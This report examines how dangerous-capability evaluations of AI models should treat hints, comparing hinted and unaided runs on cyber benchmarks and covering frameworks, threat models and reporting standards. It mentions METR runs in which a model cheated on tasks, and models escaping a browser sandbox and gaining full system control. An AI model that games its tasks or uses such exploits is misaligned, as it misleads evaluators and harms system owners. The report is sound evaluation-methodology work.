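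Each task has three scores. The unguided score is 1 if the agent retrieves the flag without the questions, and 0 otherwise. The subtask-guided score is 1 if it retrieves the flag after receiving the questions. The subtask score is the fraction of the questions it answers correctly.

In one exercise, the agent receives a file at the start that contains the username and password for the target system, but it has to notice that they are there. GPT-4o correctly identified this file in the first intermediate question, but then failed to identify the file with a second flaw. The next question named that file, and GPT-4o answered it and the remaining two correctly, including the one about the flag. Its subtask score was 4/5 and its guided score was 1, although it had not found one of the two files it needed.

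The intermediate questions thus contain parts of the solution, as an expert's choices do in expert best-of-N. Zhang and colleagues also limit the number of steps for each question separately, so a guided agent may take more steps in total than an unguided one. An evaluator could separate the effect of the questions from that of the extra steps by giving the unguided agent the same total number of steps.

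The early scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, and none solved, without guidance, a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken the fastest team almost 25 hours. Carlini and colleagues reported that by April 2026 Mythos had mostly saturated the benchmarks Anthropic used to track such skills. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found further improvement in Cybench-style exercises and greater improvement in simulated multi-step attacks.

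Once a model solves nearly every task unaided, guidance can hardly raise its score, and evaluators learn little from comparing the two modes. Anthropic has turned to previously unknown flaws, partly because a model might remember a published one. But evaluators can't write intermediate questions about a flaw until someone has found it. They can add guided runs only afterwards, as Fort and Semgrep did, and by then the answer may be in the training data of any later model.

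## What safety frameworks and the EU code ask evaluators to measure

An evaluator who has run a model with and without guidance still has to decide which score should determine the precautions. Developers make such decisions under published safety frameworks. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has one, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A typical framework sets capability thresholds, requires tests of whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if the model could otherwise "enable serious harm". A model can enable harm without recognising the crucial information if its user points that information out, so this wording leans towards the effective reading of "can", although individual thresholds often require more.

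### The EU code

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission starts enforcement on 2 August 2026.

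The EU code defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities, so that evaluators can measure the full range "that can likely be attained". Its Appendix 3.2 requires methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of eliciting too little. Its examples include more computation, better scaffolds and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Evaluators must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and match the context in which the developer expects people to use the model, for example by giving it equivalent tools.

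The first standard assumes that an attacker is helping the model, but the appendix does not mention hints. If an attacker would know that a flaw is in a program's login code, an evaluator who matches this attacker should arguably include that in the prompt. A model that fails only without the hint would then count as able to do the task. But the code defines elicitation as systematic enhancement, and naming the right file for one archive improves only the result for that archive. On this narrower reading, evaluators need to match only the attacker's scaffolds, tools and training methods, and overlooking the file still counts as a failure.

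The code also covers the risk that people lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. In that case there may be no attacker to give hints, so the expected context of use is the more relevant standard. An evaluator would give the agent its usual scaffold and instructions, and would count the task as failed if the agent overlooked the file.

Other parts of the code favour running both versions. It suggests repeating tests under different conditions, including prompts of different strength, to make results accurate, and documenting how the test differs from real use to make them informative about the real world. An evaluator who gives a hint that users would lack should therefore say so. The code also calls for enough staff and money to fix software bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score, but a model's failure to notice a clue is neither of these.

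### The developers' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says its tests should approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". Evaluators use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. They also consider what access an attacker would have, so they fine-tune the model if OpenAI intends to release its weights. Because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving, OpenAI treats any one round's result as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use.

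This passage does not mention hints either. The framework says its thresholds describe what a system might "help someone do" or "be able to do on its own", and these need different tests. The thresholds for two of its three risk areas show the difference.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Who may help the model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | A novice with basic technical training |
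| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the full production cycle of a biological threat with connected equipment | An expert in the first case, nobody in the second |
| Cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them | Not specified |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets | Nobody in the first case, and in the second only someone who sets a high-level goal |

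If an expert has to tell a model which function contains each flaw, the model has not met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, because the definition excludes human intervention. But the definition covers a "tool-augmented model", so a scaffold that automatically provides the same hint seems to be allowed. The dispute over whether the model or the scaffold deserved credit in the Mythos case would therefore matter little under this definition.

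The framework also uses "cannot" in two ways when it lists arguments that a model is safe enough to deploy. One argument is that malicious users cannot get the necessary capability out of the model. To support it, evaluators have to give the model whatever hints such users could give. Another is that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks autonomously. Failure in unaided runs is relevant evidence for this second argument, but a model that cannot do the tasks autonomously could still give malicious users the capability they need.

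The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares several developers' reported testing with Appendix 3.2 of the EU code. It notes that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests and success within five attempts in some tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Extra tokens and attempts give a model more chances to notice the information it needs, but they do not show how well it would do if a user pointed that information out. Google DeepMind's position that elicitation has no clear end point also leaves open which hints a test should include.

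### When a missing hint counts as a real limit

Under METR's more explicit elicitation guidance, evaluators aim to measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without having to make every improvement themselves. They first improve the agent on practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks and sort the remaining failures into three types.

Spurious failures have little to do with the model's underlying capability. A small amount of training, a better scaffold or a bug fix removes them, and the same fix works for nearly all tasks. Examples are ethical refusals and prompts that accidentally cut off the instructions. If a spurious failure occurs in the test, evaluators may repair it and either rerun the task or continue from that point, or they may count the run as a success.

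Real failures have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce them on the practice tasks, but must leave them in the test results. Trade-offs fall between real and spurious failures, because a fix for one task may cause trouble on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes on one task but run out of tokens on another. Evaluators may treat trade-offs like spurious failures, or they may address the most important ones on the practice tasks and count the rest as real.

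Under the guidance, a failure is spurious if evaluators could prevent it by adding "a single piece of text to the prompt for all tasks", such as a few generally useful facts or pieces of advice, and real if the model needs a hint specific to the task.

Under this rule, the archive agent's score might fall between 4 and 95 per cent. Suppose the advice "Before you give up, search the files you are allowed to read" raised its success rate to 30 per cent without harming its performance on other tasks. Evaluators could then add the advice to every prompt and report 30 per cent. If the advice made the agent waste time on tasks where the files were irrelevant, adding it would be a trade-off. The name of the file helps with only one archive, so failures that only the name would fix count as real failures.

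The guidance lists struggling to use information from earlier in the prompt as a real failure, but classes it as a trade-off if the scaffold shortens the text and makes an important detail less obvious. These cases are hard to tell apart because in both, the agent just seems to overlook a sentence. The guidance also counts a task as faulty if people who tried it for comparison implicitly used information that the agent could not get. For example, the comparison would be unfair if every human tester had known that this office keeps passphrases in text files.

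METR based these categories on experience and had not confirmed experimentally that they are distinct. Sorting failures into them can also take longer than evaluators have. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 before release, it could not confidently set an upper limit on what the model could do, partly because many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* similarly tells evaluators to find and fix "egregious failures", but it does not say whether overlooking a clue is one. It does explain what kinds of help to consider, noting that attackers differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, their computing power, and whether they know enough about a subject to write effective prompts and judge the answers. Subject knowledge lets an attacker both give hints and act as the selector, so a chemist and a novice may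 get very different results from the same model.

### Choosing the runs that match the threat

If a test is meant to estimate a danger, the threat model determines how evaluators should read "can". A threat model describes who might use the system, with what skill and help, to cause which harm. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, who leads METR, says that METR tries to work backwards from threat models when it designs tests. Evaluators can use the same approach to decide which hints to allow.

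When the danger comes from a skilled user who could supply the hint, the relevant result is the success rate with the hint. A thief who suspects that the passphrase is among the stolen files could tell the archive agent so, which makes the relevant rate 30 per cent rather than the 4 per cent it achieves unaided.

If the concern is a system acting alone, the relevant result is unaided success, together with the number of retries the system gets. With 20 independent attempts, the archive agent would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent. But suppose it may try as often as it likes, except that each failure has a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that stops it for good. Its chance of ever opening the archive is then

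0.04 / (1 − 0.96 × 0.9) ≈ 0.29.

A good alarm can matter more than a limit on attempts. If several copies of an agent work together, one that recognises the right file can message the others. Messages between copies are not outside help, so the evaluator should test the whole group unaided.

*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts when they are relevant to the threat model, as they are for writing code.

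A third concern is that a successor model or a better scaffold may soon recognise what the present model overlooks, which makes success with a hint an early warning. Unlike a model that fails even with a hint, one that can write a working attack once someone shows it the flaw lacks only the ability to find the flaw. The AI Security Institute considers elicitation experiments a promising way to forecast future capabilities, and cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

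However, this does not show that hints in particular predict what later models will do unaided. Evaluators could check by giving the same tasks, with and without hints, to several generations of models. If each generation's hinted score were close to the next generation's unaided score, hinted scores would be useful forecasts. If models continued for years to score high with hints and low without them on some tasks, a high hinted score would be a weaker warning for tasks of that kind.

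How much an early warning should count also depends on whether the developer can still react. A company that runs a model on its own servers can test it again when better scaffolds appear and restrict access if necessary. It cannot take back weights it has published, so for those models its evaluation should include improvements that others are likely to make later.

### Is anything impossible with enough hints?

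One objection to counting success with hints is that a model can do any task if given enough of them, since the last hint can be the solution. METR's warning against wrongly dismissing failures as spurious concerns the same danger.

Under a given threat model, the evaluator may give only the hints that the person in question could give, and must compare the result with what that person could do without the AI model. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry refers to "counterfactual assistance", measured against the tools available in 2021. A thief who knows the name of the file can open it and type in the passphrase herself, so the agent's 95 per cent success rate adds almost nothing to the danger she poses. A thief who knows only that one of the files holds the passphrase would have to read about 512 of them on average, so the agent can save her a lot of work even though it succeeds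 in only 30 per cent of runs.

The more of the solution a hint contains, the less the model usually adds for someone who already has the hint. The exception is when the hint is easy to get but the rest of the task is hard. For example, few people can turn a public notice about a flaw in a certain function into a working attack, even though anyone can read the notice. If a model succeeds after such a hint, that is evidence of a serious capability, even if the hint greatly narrows the search.

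A harder objection to answer is that evaluators cannot foresee which hints users will have, especially when a model has millions of users and some of them know things that no evaluator does. Averaging over all users does not solve this problem, because a small number of actors can sometimes cause disproportionate harm, as the EU code notes, and those few may have the best hints.

Evaluators do not always need to know, however. If a model fails even with the most informative hint that a relevant attacker could plausibly have, they can say that it is unlikely to succeed with less. If it succeeds without any hint, it does not matter what users know. Only the results in between depend on the users, and there the evaluator can calculate what she would have to assume. If a share h of the relevant users know the name of the file and the rest know nothing, the archive agent's average success rate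 is

0.04 + h(0.95 − 0.04).

The average reaches 10 per cent when h is about 7 per cent. Anyone who claims that it stays below 10 per cent therefore has to argue that fewer than about 7 per cent of these users would know the name, a definite claim that others can dispute. If a single success would be disastrous, the evaluator should instead ask whether anybody is likely to know the name.

Evidence about users also accumulates after release. The EU code provides for monitoring while a model is on the market, and OpenAI says it reassesses its evaluations as elicitation techniques change. Records of how people use a model can reveal hints that nobody thought of during testing. These records help little if the first misuse is catastrophic or happens on a private copy of the weights. In such cases, uncertainty about hints is a reason to take precautions before anyone has shown that the model can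 do the task.

### Astra and what OpenAI could not rule out

OpenAI took such a step with its model Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

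The "cannot" in this statement refers to what OpenAI could establish, so it does not settle what Astra could do. A company may be unable to rule out a capability because the model has it, because the tests are too easy, or because nobody has had time to run better ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written partly to meet legal requirements, says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also explains that some tests can help rule out a capability but cannot establish it.

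Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has reached a threshold. They give it a test that every model above the threshold passes, but that half of the models below it pass too. If the model fails, they can conclude that it has not reached the threshold. If it passes, the probability that it has reached the threshold rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, which clearly isn't enough to settle whether the model has the capability.

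On 18 August, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold and said that it would revise its framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, it stated that Astra did meet the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Axios also reported the designation, OpenAI's first at this level (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

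This time OpenAI gave examples. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. These results support the designation better than Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark for developing attacks from known flaws, because a model that starts from a known flaw has already received much of the help that the Critical definition excludes. On a newer set of 20 known flaws, however, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

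The meaning of "can" in the announcement is still not entirely clear. The definition requires success "without human intervention", but OpenAI's summary says that Astra can do it "with the right tools and access" and "without a person guiding each step". The summary's wording would allow a person to give one hint at the start. In the post, OpenAI does not say what the experts told the model, whether they suggested where to look, or how many attempts failed. It also describes successes against only one browser and one operating system, while the definition refers to many critical systems. OpenAI bases such decisions on all its evidence, and may have had more than it published.

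The designation applies to the model itself, not to what an ordinary customer can get from it. OpenAI got the published benchmark results using special access for security work. It reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests when it tested attempts to get around the cyber safeguards.

OpenAI acted on the weaker claim before it made the stronger one. In August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to all of the model's uses as an agent. Results obtained with hints can justify precautions in the same way. If a model exploits unknown flaws only after a person names the faulty function, its developer may be unable to rule out that a better scaffold would let it do so without the hint. That can be reason enough to tighten security, but the developer needs successful runs in which nobody names the function before it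 can claim that the model meets the Critical definition.

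## How a report can state which reading it uses

OpenAI's announcement about Astra did not make clear whether an expert had pointed the model towards the flaws it found, so readers cannot tell in which sense the model "can" find such flaws. Several research groups have proposed standard forms for documenting evaluations, but none of the forms has a separate field for information that a system had but overlooked.

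### What a score assumes

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only if one already has a theory of what capability is. Most evaluators average the results over all questions, which treats every question as equally informative and every error as random. Jo and Wilson object that a language model's errors often depend on the wording of the question, the settings and the rest of the prompt. They therefore write the score on question i as

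φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ.

Here θᵢ is the model's underlying score on the question and εᵢ is random error. The terms between them are shifts caused by the wording xᵢ, the settings h and the context c. A hint changes the context, so the archive agent's rise from 4 to 95 per cent would be a change in g(c), not in θᵢ. But someone still has to choose the neutral context, where g(c) is 0. The agent's underlying score is 0.04 if that context is the unaided prompt and 0.95 if it is the prompt that names the file.

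Jo and Wilson discuss another theory, from educational testing, in which each question requires a specified set of skills. In one version, a test-taker who has all these skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip. A test-taker who lacks any of them answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess.

Suppose the evaluators list three skills needed to open the archive: reading files, picking a passphrase out of a text and running the decryption program. The runs in which they named the file suggest that the agent has all three, so its 96 unaided failures must be slips, and the slip rate s is 0.96. If they add a fourth skill, recognising which file matters, the agent lacks it, so its 4 unaided successes are guesses, and the guess rate g is 0.04. The two evaluators who disagreed about the archive could each fit their own list of skills to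 the same runs. But slips are supposed to be occasional lapses, so a slip rate of 0.96 suggests that the three-skill list is incomplete.

Jo and Wilson found a similar effect in real data when they tested seven open-weight models on eight types of task. Two skill-based theories gave mostly similar results, but the models' social reasoning scored much higher under one than under the other. The theory that gave the higher score included an extra skill, world knowledge, so it could explain the models' poor film recommendations by a lack of knowledge instead of a lack of social reasoning.

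Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators report four items: what a higher score means, what skills or other structure the tasks have, which sources of variation the evaluators averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under other theories of capability. The first item is a natural place to state the reading of "can". The third covers hints, at least in principle, because a hint is part of the context. In their example, they use the third item to report that they did not let models choose the best of several answers. But an evaluator could fill in all four items without revealing that the models had the solution in their context.

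### Forms for describing a test

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) takes a more practical approach, with 27 questions about who made a test, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how reliable it is. Evaluators can report the prompt and settings in the section on how the test works. In the section on reliability, they can report ablations, in which they remove something to see how much it mattered, and negative controls, which should not improve the score. Runs with and without a hint would fit under ablations, and Li, Krishnan and Padman's neutral sentence under negative controls.

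Two of the fields are easy to misread. "Model access" means how much of the model the evaluator can see, not which information the model can reach. The "judge" is the person, group or program that grades the answers, and it need not be the selector. If a doctor chooses among a model's fifty diagnoses and an expert panel later grades the choice, the doctor is the selector and the panel is the judge.

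Bordes and colleagues filled in a sheet for HumanEval, the 164 programming problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S. The sheet records that automatic tests check the programs and that the prompt's format changes performance by 10 per cent. It does not record how many attempts a model gets, although Codex-S solved about twice as many problems when it had 100 attempts at each and tests to pick out a working program. The omission is understandable because the sheet describes a benchmark that evaluators may run in different ways. Whoever publishes a HumanEval score therefore has to state the number of attempts.

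A third proposal covers the reports that developers publish with new models. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which they refined with comments from 23 experts. A report earns full, half or no credit on each criterion, and only information in the report itself counts. The criteria measure how well a developer describes its tests, so a report on a badly designed test can still get full marks.

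Several of the criteria bear on unrecognised information. Developers should describe the threat model, including the type of person who might misuse the model. They should also describe their elicitation in sufficient detail, report results under alternative conditions, and give the number of runs and the uncertainty. But a developer could describe the tools, the sampling settings and the general style of the prompt and still leave readers unsure whether the prompt narrowed the search. The number of runs also differs from the number of attempts, since ten runs may be ten separate scores that the evaluator averages or ten attempts of which only the best counts.

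McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state in advance which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability. In their example, a model takes a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, and a score below 60 per cent, the level of human novices, is strong evidence that it lacks expert-level skill. They reason that the test is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, partly because it is multiple-choice. Since the model only has to pick out the right answer, a failure is informative for the same reason as a failure with a good hint. A low score on open questions without hints would be weaker evidence, because a user might be able to supply what the model overlooked. A developer who sets such a threshold therefore needs to say how much help the test gives.

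### What published papers leave out

Most academic papers fall far short of these standards. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched a large database for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested named language models on applied tasks. They used a language model to record which settings each paper disclosed. When the tested model had a reasoning mode, only 2.2 per cent of abstracts mentioned whether it was on.

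The full texts were more informative, but not by much:

| Setting | Papers that disclosed it, where it applied |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Reasoning mode on or off | 21.2% |
| Use of tools | 5.6% |
| All applicable settings | 1.18% (36 of 3,052) |

The last figure rose from 0.6 per cent for papers published in 2023 to 3 per cent for those published in 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor could obtain the full text of only about a quarter of the papers, and medicine and education were overrepresented among these. The language model may also have missed settings that a paper mentioned in passing. Still, such errors would have to be very common to change the overall result.

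Even the 71.9 per cent is only partly reassuring, because a paper can disclose that it used "zero-shot" prompts, meaning prompts without worked examples, and still leave out the wording, where a hint would be. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers from leading journals, in which 49.1 per cent gave the exact prompt.

These omissions matter more when authors draw broad conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts generalise to AI as a whole instead of the models tested. The median paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, by 10.45 points on a widely used index of model capability. The size of that lag is uncertain because most papers do not say when the tests took place. Among those that do, the median lag was only 3.52 points. These findings do not show that any particular result is wrong, and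 Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models or better settings.

Their remedy is VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that includes tools, scaffolds, prompting strategy and the number of runs per question. They want journals to reject papers that omit any of three core items: the exact model version, the "capability frame" and, where it applies, the reasoning mode. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences. The capability frame states only whether the paper makes a claim about the best available models, models in ordinary use or one tier of models, so it does not show which reading of "can" the paper uses.

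### One set of runs, several results

METR has already published a result under more than one reading. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. In its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave three figures, 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated.

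Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 40 of 100 runs, cheats in another 40 and fails in the remaining 20. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if the evaluator excludes the cheating runs, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. A task of that length is beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule, because the model succeeds less than half the time, but within it under the other two.

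Cheating is a different problem from overlooking information, but in both cases people can agree about what happened in every run and still disagree about the result. A single figure for GPT-5.6 Sol would have hidden that the highest estimate was more than 20 times the lowest, though METR considered none of the three estimates robust. Publishing several figures shows how much the result depends on the counting rule, but doesn't make any of them more accurate.

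### A minimal statement

A report should state six items whenever a system might have overlooked information it had. We compiled this list ourselves from what the earlier cases require, and nobody has yet tested it in practice.

1. **Where the information was:** in the model's weights, the prompt or the environment, and how the evaluators know that the system could reach it.
2. **What the system was told about it:** the exact wording of any hint, or at least how far it narrowed the search.
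3. **The selector:** who or what picked the answer that counted.
4. **The number of attempts:** how many tries the selector could choose from.
5. **The success rates:** unaided and with each hint, with intervals that show the uncertainty.
6. **The reading of "can":** whether the headline claim is that the system succeeds when someone simply asks it to, or that it would succeed if someone pointed out the right information.

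The evidence needed for the first item depends on where the information is. If it is in a file, the evaluators need only check that the agent has permission to open it. If it is in the model's weights, they might ask the model for it directly in a separate run.

The table shows which fields of the four proposals come closest to each item.

| Item | Evaluation Card | Eval Factsheets | STREAM | VERSIO-AI |
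|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the information was | None | None | Example question, in some cases | Tools and retrieval, in part |
| What the system was told | Factors held fixed | Protocol | Elicitation techniques | Prompting strategy |
| Selector | Factors held fixed | Judge, if it also selects | None | None |
| Attempts | Factors held fixed | Protocol | Number of runs, in part | Runs per question, in part |
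| Unaided and hinted rates | None | Ablations | Alternative conditions | None |
| Reading of "can" | Meaning of a higher score | None | Score thresholds, in part | None |

The statement must also define "the system". Carro and colleagues distinguish a system's identity conditions, such as its name, version and architecture, from its operational context, such as its tools, settings and computing budget. The report should state whether the system includes the scaffold, since that determines which runs are unaided.

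### The archive example written out

A vague report on the archive agent might read: "With appropriate elicitation, the agent can open encrypted archives, with a success rate of 95 per cent." Every word of this is defensible if naming the file counts as elicitation. The full statement takes more space:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Where the information was | The passphrase was in one of 1,024 files that the agent had permission to read. Nothing marked the file. |
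| What the system was told | Unaided: only to open the archive. Vague hint: one of the files holds the passphrase. Specific hint: the name of that file. |
| Selector | The archive, which opens only with the right passphrase. |
| Attempts | One run per score. Within a run, the agent could try any number of passphrases. |
| Success rates (95% intervals) | Unaided: 4 of 100 (2 to 10%). Vague hint: 30 of 100 (22 to 40%). Specific hint: 95 of 100 (89 to 98%). |
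| Reading of "can" | Transparent: when someone simply asks it to, the agent usually cannot open this archive. Effective: it can, since it nearly always does so once someone names the file. |

If there is room for only one sentence, evaluators could write, "The agent opened this archive in 4 of 100 runs without help and in 95 of 100 when we named the file that held the passphrase."

Readers of the full statement, such as a regulator or a company that wants to leave the agent alone with its archives, would not mistake the 95 per cent for what the agent achieves by itself. Because the statement includes the rates with hints, they also would not take the 4 per cent as proof that the agent lacks the skill or would be useless to a thief.

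Stating the selector and the number of attempts keeps readers from assuming that repeated runs would help equally in every task. They would help a great deal here, because the archive confirms the right passphrase, but not in a task such as diagnosis, where nothing confirms the right answer.

The vague version also refers to "encrypted archives" in general, although the evaluators tested only one. The intervals above cover the variation between runs on that archive, not the differences between archives. To support a general claim, the evaluators would have to test many archives and treat each as a unit when they calculate the uncertainty. Jo and Wilson do this for questions asked in several wordings. They repeatedly draw a random sample of the questions, keeping all the wordings of each question together, and measure how much the average varies.

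The difference can be large. Suppose the evaluators run the agent five times on each of 20 archives, and all 4 of its successes are on the same archive. If they draw 20 archives at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of leaving out that archive is (19/20)²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The interval for the success rate would then start at 0 rather than 2 per cent.

The evaluators should also report how many files the agent tried in each run, because the full statement does not rule out that the agent found the right file by chance in its 4 unaided successes.

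### What the statement costs

The most obvious drawback is the extra runs, but evaluators may not need many. If the agent succeeded in 9 of 10 runs with the specific hint, the 95 per cent interval would be about 60 to 98 per cent, far above the unaided rate. In Anthropic's search for the OpenBSD flaw, ten hinted runs would have added only about 1 per cent to the cost of the roughly one thousand unaided runs, and probably less, because the hint would narrow the search.

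Giving hints only on the tasks that the system failed saves money but overstates the effect of the hint, because a system that fails once may succeed the next time without help, as Gemma 4 31B did with the FreeBSD flaw. Evaluators can allow for this by rerunning the failed tasks both with and without the hint.

Writing good hints may take more work than running the tests that use them. Someone has to know the solution, find the information the system overlooked, and make sure the hint does not give away more than intended. McCaslin and colleagues wanted their standard to add little to the work of a careful evaluation, and developers often write these reports under severe time pressure. When there is no time for hinted runs, a report can state that nobody tested the system with hints. Readers would then at least know that a low unaided score may not reflect a lack of skill.

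Publishing the full statement can also be dangerous. A hint may reveal the function that contains an unpatched flaw or the step at which a novice's attempt to make a pathogen usually fails. Even the success rates can be risky to publish, because attackers can infer from a large gap between them that the right hint is worth looking for.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave sensitive details out of its report and show them to an independent body, such as a government's AI safety institute, which confirms in the report that it has seen them. This seems practical, because several developers already share details of their tests with such institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). If the sensitive detail is a hint, the public report could say that the hint named one of 42 parts of a file, without identifying the part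 or the file. The independent body should also check that the hint did not contain the solution, since readers cannot check this without seeing the wording.

The last difficulty is that many readers want a single number. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that benchmarks are mainly tools for fast development, for which a simple average is good enough. They accept such scores as legitimate but reply that the scores rest on assumptions that cause trouble when people use the scores for other purposes. A team that compares two versions of its own model every week with the same prompts does not need the full statement each time, but it does when it cites the score as evidence that the model is safe.

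A report can honestly give a single number if it states the condition in the same sentence, as in "4 per cent without help". The threat model determines which number to choose. People who repeat a result tend to drop its condition, so the condition should not be in a footnote or an appendix. Gringras and Salahshoor describe an imaginary study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, without reasoning, tools or web search. The study's abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then announces that AI fails at it. A journalist could also shorten "opens the archive in 4 per cent of runs without help", but it would become misleading only if they cut "without help".
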